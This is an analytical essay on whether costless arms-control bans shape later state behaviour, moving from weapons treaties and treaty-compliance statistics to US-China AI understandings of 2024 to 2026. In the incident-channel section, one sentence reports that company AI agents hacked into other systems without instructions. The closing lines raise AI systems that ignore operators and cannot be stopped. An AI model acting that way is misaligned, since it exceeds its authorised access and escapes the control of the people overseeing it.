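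Existing investment helps explain the Soviet violation of the biological weapons ban. The Soviet programme had laboratories, generals and scientists with an interest in its survival, while the American one had lost its political support before the treaty was signed. Investment explains less about the balloon ban, since no power had a fleet of bombers in 1907. The expectation that aircraft would be militarily useful was enough to make the leading air powers refuse that ban.

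Comparing how the two superpowers behaved under the biological weapons ban is more useful than comparing the three agreements, because the same text bound both countries. The United States complied, as far as anyone has shown, and the Soviet Union did not, so the treaty's terms alone can't explain what happened. The Americans had given up the weapon for their own reasons, and a secret programme would have had to survive scrutiny from Congress and the press, and leaks by officials. The Soviet army still wanted the weapon and faced none of these obstacles, so the convention may never have been costless for Moscow.

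These three agreements do not show how often costless bans fail, because they were chosen for a change in the weapon's value or for strain on the ban. Others, like the seabed ban, have survived without a serious test. The three cases also differ in treaty length, inspections and existing programmes all at once, so the effect of each cannot be separated. They do show that a ban that is easy to sign can become hard to keep. None of them combines a costless ban, strong inspections and a weapon that later became valuable, which is the combination that matters most to a negotiator. States seldom agree to strong inspections of something nobody wants, so few cases show whether such inspections would have worked.

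## How can a costless agreement change later behaviour, and how would we know?

Even a costless ban may make a weapon harder to acquire once the weapon becomes worth having. Scholars and officials have proposed several ways this could happen. Each should leave evidence in budgets, legal opinions, statutes or meeting minutes.

### What to look for in the record

Once a laboratory, a contractor and a branch of the armed forces depend on a weapons programme, they will lobby to keep it. A ban agreed before the programme is funded may stop such a group from forming. If it does, we should find records of people who proposed the weapon when it became practical but had no office or budget to support them. A lack of funding alone is weak evidence that the ban had this effect, since the Pentagon had no plan to pay for seabed missiles even before the Seabed Treaty.

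A ban also gives government lawyers grounds to object. Many armed forces check whether a new weapon is legal before they buy it, so if a ban works, we should find plans that were changed after a legal objection. In February 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq, the American defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, complained to Congress that rules on tear gas had put his forces in a "straitjacket". The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids using tear gas as a method of warfare, and Rumsfeld plainly wanted more freedom to use it. But lawyers can also reinterpret a treaty to permit more. In 1985 the Reagan administration adopted a new legal reading of the ABM Treaty that would have allowed tests of space-based defences, though under pressure from Congress it kept its tests within the older reading.

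Domestic law can outlast the government that signed the treaty. In 1990, 15 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect, Congress made it a federal crime to develop or possess biological weapons. An American president can probably withdraw from a treaty without Congress, but needs Congress to repeal a statute. The link between such a law and the treaty is easy to find, since the law usually cites the treaty. Showing that the law ever stopped anyone in government is harder, and such a law does nothing where the state itself runs a secret programme.

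An agreed rule may also make a violation easier to name and punish. After a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus in August 2013, the United States threatened air strikes, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. Ordinary bombs and shells had killed far more Syrians without provoking the same threat, which is what we would expect if the ban mattered. But Iraq used gas against Iran and its own Kurdish population in the 1980s and suffered little for it, although it belonged to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical weapons in war.

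Finally, regular meetings under one agreement can lead to others. Members of the Antarctic Treaty went on to negotiate agreements on seals and marine life and, in 1991, a ban on mining. They had first written a convention to regulate mining, but dropped it when Australia and France refused to accept it. These later agreements required some states to give up things they might have wanted, but they concerned conservation and minerals, so they are weak evidence that meetings about a costless ban can lead rivals to give up valuable weapons.

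### Can a ban become a taboo?

A taboo exists when people treat an act as wrong in itself and stop weighing its advantages case by case. We would expect officials under a taboo to reject a useful weapon without much calculation, or to complain that the taboo is in their way.

The political scientist Richard Price traced such a taboo in *A Genealogy of the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1995), starting with a ban that appears to have failed completely. In 1899 the Hague conference prohibited projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. No army had them, so the states that joined the ban gave up nothing. In April 1915 Germany released chlorine at Ypres from cylinders, which the ban did not cover because they were not projectiles, and both sides were soon firing gas shells.

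Price argues that the declaration still mattered because it had set gas apart as an illegitimate weapon before anyone used it. Diplomats could then treat the gas attacks of the First World War as violations of an existing rule, and they built on that rule in the 1920s. The Geneva Protocol describes the use of gas as already "justly condemned by the general opinion of the civilized world". High explosives killed far more soldiers in that war but never acquired the same stigma. On Price's account, states accepted the ban because they gave up little by doing so, but later found it embarrassing to break.

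The argument would be stronger with evidence that the 1920s bans would not have happened without the 1899 ban. Gas had blinded and choked many soldiers in the First World War, and that alone might have produced a campaign against it.

*The Nuclear Taboo* (Tannenwald, 1999) makes a similar claim about nuclear weapons, that deterrence is a wrong or incomplete explanation of why no state has used them since 1945. A later book by Tannenwald examines four occasions when American leaders considered using them: Japan in 1945, Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf War of 1991. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (2025) notes that the Eisenhower administration seriously considered using atomic weapons to end the Korean War. At a meeting in March 1953, Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the taboo on these weapons would have to be destroyed, so they evidently saw it as an obstacle.

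Deterrence and low military value can explain much of the same restraint. By 1953 the Soviet Union had the bomb and could have struck American allies. In Vietnam there were few targets worth a nuclear weapon, and scientists advising the Pentagon concluded in 1967 that using them would bring little advantage and might invite retaliation in kind. Fear of retaliation also discouraged gas attacks in the Second World War, but it does not explain American restraint in the Pacific in 1945 well, because Japan could no longer do much to retaliate. Some American officers wanted to use gas against dug-in Japanese troops, but the United States did not. It had not ratified the Geneva Protocol, so if a norm held it back, the norm had spread beyond the treaty's members.

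A defender of the taboo explanation can add that deterrence alone does not explain why leaders fear some kinds of retaliation more than others that would do as much damage. Ideas about which weapons are unacceptable may be part of the reason. This is a fair point, but it makes the two explanations harder to separate.

The nuclear case has another weakness as evidence about costless agreements. Nuclear weapons were valuable, and no treaty forbade the United States to use them. The case may show that a norm can restrain a powerful state, but not that signing a costless ban creates such a norm. Price's history of gas weapons is more relevant.

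### What citizens think

If bans work partly through public opinion, telling people that an act is illegal should make them less willing to support it. A survey experiment can test this because researchers choose at random whom to tell.

Experiments on whether international law reduces public support for torture have had mixed results. In *International Law, Constitutional Law, and Public Support for Torture*, Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg (2016) gave some American respondents the argument that torture violates international law. A bare majority of those who heard no legal argument supported torture, and support was not statistically significantly lower among those who heard this one. An earlier experiment by Geoffrey Wallace had found that legal commitments did lower support. Many Americans already had firm views on torture, so the law might have more influence when it concerns an obscure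 weapon that people have no opinion about.

Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested the nuclear taboo in *Atomic Aversion* (2013) by asking Americans whether they preferred a nuclear or a conventional strike to destroy a terrorist group's nuclear laboratory. When both were equally likely to succeed, about a fifth preferred the nuclear strike. When the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed, about half preferred it. These answers look more like a calculation of military value than a taboo. But officials who would have to give the order may think differently from survey respondents.

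### Screening and constraining

An agreement screens when it attracts states that would have complied anyway, and constrains when it changes what its members do. The best-known statistical attempt to separate the two effects examines Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement. A country that accepts Article VIII permanently promises not to block payments for imports, interest on foreign loans and other current bills. The Fund offers no direct reward for accepting, and usually urges a country to accept only after it has lifted most of its restrictions, so the promise requires little change at first, much like a costless ban. Its value depends on what the country does when a crisis makes restrictions tempting again.

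Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, used yearly data on 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Countries that had accepted the IMF's Article VIII restricted payments in 26 per cent of yearly observations, compared with 76 per cent for other countries. Much of that gap could reflect wealth or economic luck, so Simmons used a logit model, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and controlled for trade shocks, growth, currency reserves, borrowing from the IMF and the time since a country's last restriction.

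With these controls, an otherwise identical country had an 87 per cent chance of restricting payments without the commitment and a 69 per cent chance with it. The effect peaked at about 27 percentage points two years after a country lifted its restrictions and had almost vanished by the sixth year, when few countries restricted payments with or without the commitment. Simmons suggests that by then governments had dismantled the offices that ran the restrictions and businesses had adapted to openness. A weapons ban that kept a constituency for the weapon from forming would work in much the same way.

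Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, objected that economic control variables can't capture a government's determination to keep its economy open, which could lead it both to sign and to avoid restrictions. Among countries that eventually signed, the share restricting payments fell from 70 to 31 per cent over roughly the four years before signing. A difference between signatories and other countries may therefore reflect that determination rather than the treaty.

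To deal with this, von Stein estimated three linked equations that predict which countries sign, which signatories restrict payments, and which non-signatories do. If a country signs when its measured circumstances suggest it wouldn't, and then restricts payments less than they suggest it would, some unmeasured trait probably explains both. In the model, the unexplained parts of signing and restricting had a correlation of −0.53 among signatories, which is strong evidence of screening if the model is right. After allowing for screening, von Stein found that the commitment lowered the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in a country's first year of open payments and had almost no effect after that.

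Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. If breaking a promise harms a government, mainly governments that expect to keep it will sign, and the prospect of that harm will still discourage them from breaking it later. Governments might also lift restrictions early because they plan to sign. In that case, some of the change before signing is an effect of the treaty, and von Stein's method wrongly counts it as screening. Von Stein had considered this possibility and thought it unlikely, partly because restrictions became more common again after the year of signing.

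The statistical part of the reply was more damaging. Von Stein's model included a marker for every year after a country had signed. Because that marker perfectly predicts that the country is a signatory, a model of this type has no valid solution. Simmons and Hopkins also reran the model with the correlations set to zero, which amounts to assuming no hidden screening. The estimated first-year effect rose only from 9.8 to 13.7 points, so most of the drop from the original estimate came from other choices, especially how the model handled time.

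They then took 66 cases in which a country signed and looked for similar cases in which the country had not. They compared six-year periods, matching on earlier restrictions and the estimated probability of signing. As rough measures of political will, they added openness to foreign capital, membership of the world trade system and democracy. Between 42 and 47 of the 66 cases had a good match. Signing lowered the chance of restrictions by 17.7 percentage points in the same year, though the margin of error just included zero, and by 24.2 points in the next. An important difference that they didn't measure could still explain the result, which was von Stein's original worry.

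In *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018) reanalysed the dispute with a model that allows for hidden differences but assumes less about how they are distributed. They concluded that both sides were partly right. The commitment reduced the chance of restrictions among signatories by 5.9 percentage points, and the effect lasted about a decade. Non-signatories would have changed more if they had signed, by 10.5 points, which they read as evidence of screening.

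| Estimate | How it deals with selection | Fall in the chance of restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison | Not at all | 50 points |
| Simmons | Economic controls | 18 points, with a peak of 27 |
| Von Stein | Linked equations for signing and restricting | 13 points in the first year, then almost none |
| Simmons and Hopkins | Matched pairs | 17.7 points in the year of signing, 24.2 in the next |
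| Braumoeller and colleagues | Linked equations with looser assumptions | 5.9 points for signatories, for about a decade |

These figures measure slightly different things, but all the adjusted estimates are much smaller than the simple gap and none is zero throughout, so the promise probably constrained governments somewhat. Von Stein found that the hidden differences that made countries more likely to sign also made them less likely to restrict payments afterwards, whereas Braumoeller and colleagues found the opposite among signatories.

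The result may not carry over to weapons. The Fund publishes which countries restrict payments, and investors can take their money elsewhere within days, but a secret laboratory faces neither pressure.

Studies of treaties also find effects too easily. In *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016) reran 94 statistical models from 16 studies to test whether WTO membership appeared to affect outcomes it had little or nothing to do with. Membership appeared to have a statistically significant effect on 34 per cent of these outcomes, whereas chance alone should produce about 5 per cent at the usual standard of significance.

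### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is the closest thing arms control has to a large sample, because nearly every country belongs. All members except five recognised nuclear powers promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The promise is costless for a country with no interest in the bomb. *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that 6 of 13 statistical studies linked membership to less proliferation, while the other 7 found mixed results or no clear relationship.

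In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for selection, since countries less likely to seek nuclear weapons may be more likely to join the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, then matched members with non-members that were similar on that and other measures. In a given year, a non-member had an estimated 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons, compared with 1.14 per cent for a member. They calculated that an unmeasured difference between the two groups would have to be quite large to reverse the result.

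Such a difference could exist, because governments that want the bomb have good reason to hide it. There are also few nuclear programmes to study, and historians disagree about when some of them began, so reclassifying a handful can change the result. CSIS still considers the study the best statistical evidence, but doubts that statistics can ever settle the question. The ideal test would compare our history with one in which the treaty never existed.

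CSIS also describes countries that join the treaty under one government and later come under another with nuclear ambitions. Such members matter a great deal for costless bans. Iran ratified the treaty in 1970 under the Shah, and the revolutionary government that took over in 1979 inherited the commitment. When inspectors uncovered years of undeclared nuclear work, the treaty's rules gave other governments a legal basis for complaint and, from 2006, for United Nations sanctions. North Korea, by contrast, joined in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in 2003.

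Much of the restraint on Iran came from inspectors and the threat of sanctions. So even if Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate is exactly right, it measures the combined effect of the promise, the inspections and the penalties. A costless ban with no inspectors should have a smaller effect.

### When a ban makes things worse

A costless ban might also do harm by making a government feel safe enough to watch its rival less closely, as some suspect happened with Soviet biological weapons. If that happened, we would expect to find that intelligence agencies moved people and money away from the banned weapon soon after the signing, and that analysts cited the treaty to explain away suspicious reports.

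Arms control has sometimes led to more military effort rather than complacency. In 1972 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird made his support for the SALT agreements depend on money for a new missile submarine and a new bomber. The Joint Chiefs supported the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 on condition that the United States kept up a vigorous programme of underground tests. These agreements limited things the military cared about, so it had reason to demand compensation. A costless ban would give generals less to bargain with, so it might be more likely to lead to complacency.

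The test ban also shows how an agreement can legitimise what it leaves out. The treaty stopped the superpowers from testing in the air, where their tests had spread fallout and alarmed the public. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, nearly all underground and with much less protest. Evidence of this effect would include officials who defend a weapon by saying that the treaty permits it, and campaigns that lose members after a partial success.

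Negotiating a costless ban may also take effort away from a more valuable one. The seabed talks may not have done so, because the comprehensive test ban they displaced at Geneva was already stalled. To show that a costless ban had this effect, a historian would need to find a more valuable proposal that was close to agreement and lost its negotiators or political support to the costless one.

### Separating the effects

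We learn most when a banned weapon suddenly becomes more useful to members and non-members alike. Suppose 40 states sign a ban and 40 do not. At signing, 2 of the signatories and 10 of the others have research programmes that could lead to the weapon. Years later, a new technology makes the weapon much more attractive, and the numbers rise to 6 and 22. The gap between the two groups' shares has grown from 20 percentage points to 40. The original 20 points can't be an effect of keeping the treaty, since they were there at the start, but the additional 20 may be.

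That conclusion holds only if both groups would have reacted to the technology in the same way without the ban, which is doubtful, because signatories may care less about weapons of that kind. Researchers could check by looking at a similar weapon the treaty doesn't cover. If signatories are as slow to pursue that weapon as the banned one, their restraint probably has little to do with the ban. If they pursue it as eagerly as non-signatories, the ban probably held them back from the banned one. If they pursue it more eagerly than non-signatories, the ban may have shifted the competition to the uncovered weapon.

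## What have the United States and China agreed about AI, and what does it cost them?

American and Chinese leaders reached four agreements about AI between November 2024 and November 2026, on who decides to use nuclear weapons, a regular dialogue, a channel for reporting incidents, and human involvement in major military action. None is a treaty, and none seems to have ended a weapons programme. What each agreement requires the two governments to give up militarily depends on what they had already promised or planned, and on how they interpret some very short texts.

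### Lima, November 2024

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, six months after President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold them. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two governments announced no agreement and held no second round before Biden left office. In 2024, each government co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI in the UN General Assembly, but both resolutions covered only non-military uses of AI.

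In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. China's foreign ministry published an almost identical sentence. In both accounts, they also said that military AI should be developed "in a prudent and responsible manner", which is too vague to rule anything out.

The United States gave up nothing by agreeing to the Lima statement. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use. The Lima statement is narrower, covering only the decision. A state could let software identify incoming missiles and recommend a response, and still comply as long as a person gave the order. A few weeks before the statement, General Anthony Cotton,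 who commanded American nuclear forces, had said that AI should speed up the handling of information but never make the decision. The statement left the military free to use AI as he wanted, much as the Seabed Treaty left the navy free to use its listening devices.

China probably gave up nothing either. It has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and the Communist Party leadership controls them closely, so it had little reason to let a computer launch them. But the Pentagon believes China is preparing to launch missiles on warning of an attack, before enemy warheads land. That would leave its leaders only minutes to decide, and they might then want more automation than they do now.

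Two months before Lima, at a conference in Seoul, China declined to endorse a declaration on military AI that included a commitment to human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The declaration covered much else, so the refusal is weak evidence of what China wanted for its nuclear forces. American officials wanted China to make the commitment, and in May 2024 one of them publicly urged China and Russia to match the American promise.

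### Beijing and Washington, 2026

In February 2026, about 35 governments signed another non-binding declaration on military AI at a conference in Spain, but the United States and China both declined. The declaration affirmed human responsibility for weapons that use AI, a principle both countries already said they supported. Their refusals may have had more to do with dislike of multilateral rules than with any weapon.

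When President Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). They also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, which committed them only to talking.

The US Treasury took a leading part in what followed. Officials discussed AI during trade consultations just before Xi's visit to Washington in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on creating a channel for AI incidents, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two governments had little trust to build on, and PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) described each as seeing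 the other as the problem.

On the morning of the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). China's public position was different. At the White House that day, Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026).

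The two governments then published separate accounts of what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
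| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | "for SI incidents" | "for AI incidents" |

Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence", not only systems far more capable than people. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text omitted it. The difference is trivial in practice, but it shows that the two governments can describe even a three-sentence agreement differently.

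### A channel that is cheap until someone uses it

An incident channel limits no weapon, so neither military gives up any capability by setting one up. The closest precedent is a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. Neither side wanted the other to mistake such an accident for an attack.

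Using the channel could put a government at a disadvantage, though. A government that reports a serious AI incident tells its rival that a leading laboratory has made a mistake, and it may have to reveal how the system failed or what it can do. If the flaw hasn't been fixed, the warning could help the rival exploit it. A government might therefore wait until the news is about to become public anyway, when a warning is much less useful.

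Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. According to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*, OpenAI and Anthropic had already reported that their AI agents hacked into other systems without instructions to do so. Those incidents might have tested the channel, and a rule that covered them would oblige Washington to call Beijing about the conduct of American companies.

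Experience with other hotlines is discouraging. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In September 2026 the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, told Fortune that the emphasis on working-level contact suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". This is the managerial case for a shallow agreement, and it depends on officials continuing to meet after the leaders have left.

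The two governments soon described the September result differently. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). A day later, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing the technology because doing so would make it harder for American companies to stay ahead.

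### Two accounts of Shenzhen

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent set out what Washington wanted from the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He also said the approaching meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue.

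Trump and Xi met there for about an hour on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. He said humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

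The official Chinese account is different. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The report does not mention military decisions. It also attributes the point about AI to Xi, whereas it says that the two sides "agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relationship.

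A short official report leaves out most of an hour's conversation, so the omission does not amount to a denial. Xi's phrase is broader than Bessent's, and a government that wants AI always under human control can hardly object to human involvement in major attacks. But if a Chinese commander later broke the rule Bessent described, Beijing could say it had never published that rule. The Lima statement was harder to disown because both governments had published it in nearly the same words.

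Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least minimal guardrails on AI but had not discussed what they would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation of AI.

Public reports do not show whether the dialogue held a separate session in November. EconoTimes described the talks as still due on the 17th. The two governments may be counting the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange.

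### What "major" and "involved" leave open

The two halves of Bessent's sentence state rules that would restrict militaries to very different degrees. The first covers *any* military decision that AI makes, while the second covers only *major* actions. Later in the interview he narrowed the rule again, saying that no major operation "should be launched without a human being involved". That wording may not cover anything that happens after an operation begins.

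| Possible reading | What it would rule out | Military cost today |
|---|---|---|
| A person must order the start of a war or a large attack | An AI system starting one on its own | Probably none |
| A person must approve each large strike during a campaign | AI planning and launching a series of strikes without further approval | Small, but it could grow |
| A person must approve every use of force | Defences that fire automatically, and drones that choose their own targets | High |

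Both countries almost certainly meant something close to the first reading. American warships have carried guns that can shoot down missiles automatically since the 1980s, because an attack may arrive too fast for a sailor to respond. The US Navy would not give them up over a televised remark, and Chinese warships carry similar guns.

American rules on autonomous weapons were also looser than a strict reading of Bessent's words. A 2023 Pentagon directive required designers to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It made senior officials review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though it exempted some defensive systems. It did not require a person to approve each attack, so an army following it could field a drone that selects and attacks targets on its own.

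The Pentagon has shown that it values this freedom. In February 2026 it clashed with Anthropic, which would not let the military use its models in fully autonomous weapons. Pentagon officials said they had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement, but they refused to let a supplier restrict any lawful use. The Joint Chiefs had taken much the same attitude to limits on seabed weapons. A ban on full autonomy would therefore take away an option the United States values, even if a ban on AI starting a war would not.

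China's stated position leaves it similar room to develop autonomous weapons. In 2018 it told UN negotiators that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. But it defined such weapons so narrowly that few people would want one. The definition covered only weapons that, among other traits, were impossible to stop once started and could learn beyond what their makers expected, so a drone with an off switch would not count. Chinese military writers expect AI to transform warfare, and the Chinese armed forces are investing heavily in drones that can work together.

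The word "involved" is even weaker than "major". A general who approves each target is involved in an attack, but so is an engineer who wrote the targeting rules months earlier, or an officer who watches a screen and could press a stop button. In Lima, the two countries promised human *control*, which at least implies that someone can refuse. The Shenzhen agreement covers much more military activity, but by Bessent's account it requires a weaker human role.

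Even a person with the power to refuse may not use it well. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew. The system had misclassified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the soldiers, though formally involved in the decision, had very little time to question it. If AI produces targets faster than officers can examine them, an army could keep a human involved in every strike and lose hardly any speed, because the human would just approve its targets.

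Both words also leave out many of the ways governments may use AI. Breaking into a rival's power grid to prepare for war might count as a major military action, or as espionage, which armies often leave to intelligence agencies. In the same interview, Bessent complained about Chinese models being used in cyberattacks, but he did not suggest that the understanding covered such attacks.

### "Nothing to do with competition"

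Bessent said that competition between the two countries would not affect the understanding, and that agreeing a human should be involved in launching a major operation had "nothing to do with competition." This sounds like an admission that neither country gives up any military advantage by following the rule. If either side expected to win battles by leaving people out of such decisions, a promise to include them would be part of the competition.

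Bessent's remark is weaker evidence than it looks, because he had reason to make it whether or not it was true. He had helped to arrange the Shenzhen rule, and in the television interview he was presenting the understanding as a major achievement of the trip while assuring an American audience that it had conceded nothing to China. He is also the Treasury secretary, not a commander who would have to fight under the rule. A Pentagon assessment of the rule would be better evidence.

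The administration was reluctant to negotiate where it thought the AI race with China was at stake. Trump said in September that working with Xi on AI governance would hurt American companies, and Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The administration did reach an understanding on a point that it thought would not affect the race. The selection version of the sceptics' claim predicts this pattern, and the American choice of the seabed treaty in 1969 also fits it.

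Chinese officials may not separate AI risks from competition as Americans do. In Geneva they raised American technology restrictions at a meeting about AI risks, which suggests that they saw the two as connected. The separation may also stop making sense to Americans. Today a human decision to launch a major operation takes days or weeks, and waiting for one puts neither side at a military disadvantage. If AI systems came to plan and fight whole campaigns faster than people could follow, a country that made its systems wait for a human decision might lose a battle, and the understanding would then greatly affect competition.

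### The chip controls of the same week

On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rule also covers data centres outside China, where Chinese companies could rent computing power that they could not buy at home. It took effect on the day of the summit, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Bessent said that the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia, remained the most advanced that China could buy with a licence. He added that Chinese companies were ordering few of them as they tried to develop their own.

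The chip controls lose American companies sales, and China can retaliate by restricting its exports of rare earths, the metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. BigGo Finance listed rare earth supply among the disputes the summit left unresolved. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described the chip controls as a source of fresh friction. Washington accepted the lost sales and the risk of retaliation without asking China for anything in return. By the logic of costly signals, Beijing could learn more about American priorities from the chip controls than from the promise about human involvement.

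The contrast fits the sceptics' argument, but the two measures are not exact counterparts. The chip rule is an American restriction on China, and American companies bear part of the cost, but it does not limit American AI. A closer comparison would be a decision by the United States to slow its own most advanced training, and the administration had shown no interest in one. The week's events therefore show that Washington would accept losses to keep its lead, but not how much it would give up to make both countries' AI safer.

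The timing can also support a more hopeful interpretation. The dispute over chips did not stop the leaders from meeting or, according to Bessent, from agreeing about military AI. An understanding that requires little of either side can survive a dispute that would have ended a more ambitious one, although its survival is a small achievement if it has no practical consequences.

### What should they seek next?

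American specialists disagree about whether small agreements like these are the right kind. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, who write on technology policy, want the two countries to take safety measures in parallel without bargaining over them. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, also favours parallel action. If each government fears what its own companies' models might do, it has reason to regulate them whatever its rival does. Neither government has to inspect the other or prove that its concessions are equal.

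Some Chinese writing supports the premise. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, argued in *TIME* in 2025 that China was already taking AI safety seriously and that the United States should too. On that view, Chinese regulators are acting for domestic reasons and do not need an American concession to continue.

Parallel action has worked between rivals before. In September 1991 the first President Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev answered eight days later with similar cuts, without a treaty or inspections. But the Soviet Union was collapsing, and both governments had their own reasons for wanting those weapons in fewer hands. By contrast, after President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, the Soviet Union expanded its programme. Parallel action suits measures that each state wants anyway,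 but helps little when one state would act only if the other did too.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, disagrees on roughly this point. He wants constraints that apply to both sides. Such an agreement could cover things that neither country would give up alone, so it could go much further than anything signed so far. It would also bring back the transparency-security trade-off, this time over data centres and AI models. And if the United States is ahead, equal limits may set it back more than China, which makes relative gains a serious obstacle.

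Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, favours agreed red lines and crisis management. Of the American proposals, this is the closest to what the governments have already done, and much of the remaining work is practical. Officials could agree on a list of incidents that require a call, name who would answer, and run a test. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) describes an expert discussion at the Brookings Institution in October about practical ways to conduct the dialogue. Work like this would give the September agreement some depth, because a promise to report a particular kind of incident is specific enough for a government to break.

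Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general, made a similar case in 2020. They described talks between Chinese and American experts about which targets should be off limits to weapons that use AI. Later talks in the same unofficial series produced a shared glossary of AI terms. The trouble with "major" and "involved" is largely one of definition, so the two armies could find it useful to agree on what those words mean even if neither learned anything about the other's intentions.

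The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, wants the two countries to discuss the pace of AI development. Of all the proposals, this one interferes most directly with the race. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, which KSL's report cites, 55 per cent of American respondents said it would be good to slow AI development. But a slowdown could give the country that is behind more time to catch up, so American officials would suspect China of wanting one for that reason. Some of the Americans who designed the ABM Treaty had hoped to gain from a delay in the same way.

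Sceptics expect Beijing to exploit any deal, by breaking it in secret or by demanding access to chips in exchange for safety promises it would have kept anyway. A state has little reason to break a promise not to let AI start a war, but it would have a strong reason to break a limit on the speed of development. The risk of trading chips for an empty promise is greatest when an agreement requires neither side to give up anything it wants, but so far Washington does not seem to have made such a trade.

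The sceptics' favourite precedent is the agreement of September 2015, in which Xi and President Obama promised that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Three years later, American officials accused China of violating it. Chinese hacking of American companies did seem to fall in the meantime, but the security company FireEye found that the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye suggested that Xi's military reforms and American pressure, including criminal charges against five Chinese officers in May 2014, had contributed to the decline.

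## Would a ban on losing control of AI cost a military anything?

The understanding that Bessent described in Shenzhen concerns who orders a major operation. A ban on losing control of AI would instead concern whether an AI system obeys its operators and whether they can stop it if it doesn't. A general would probably have little reason to object to such a ban, because a system that ignores its operators is useless to them and may endanger their own troops as much as the enemy's.

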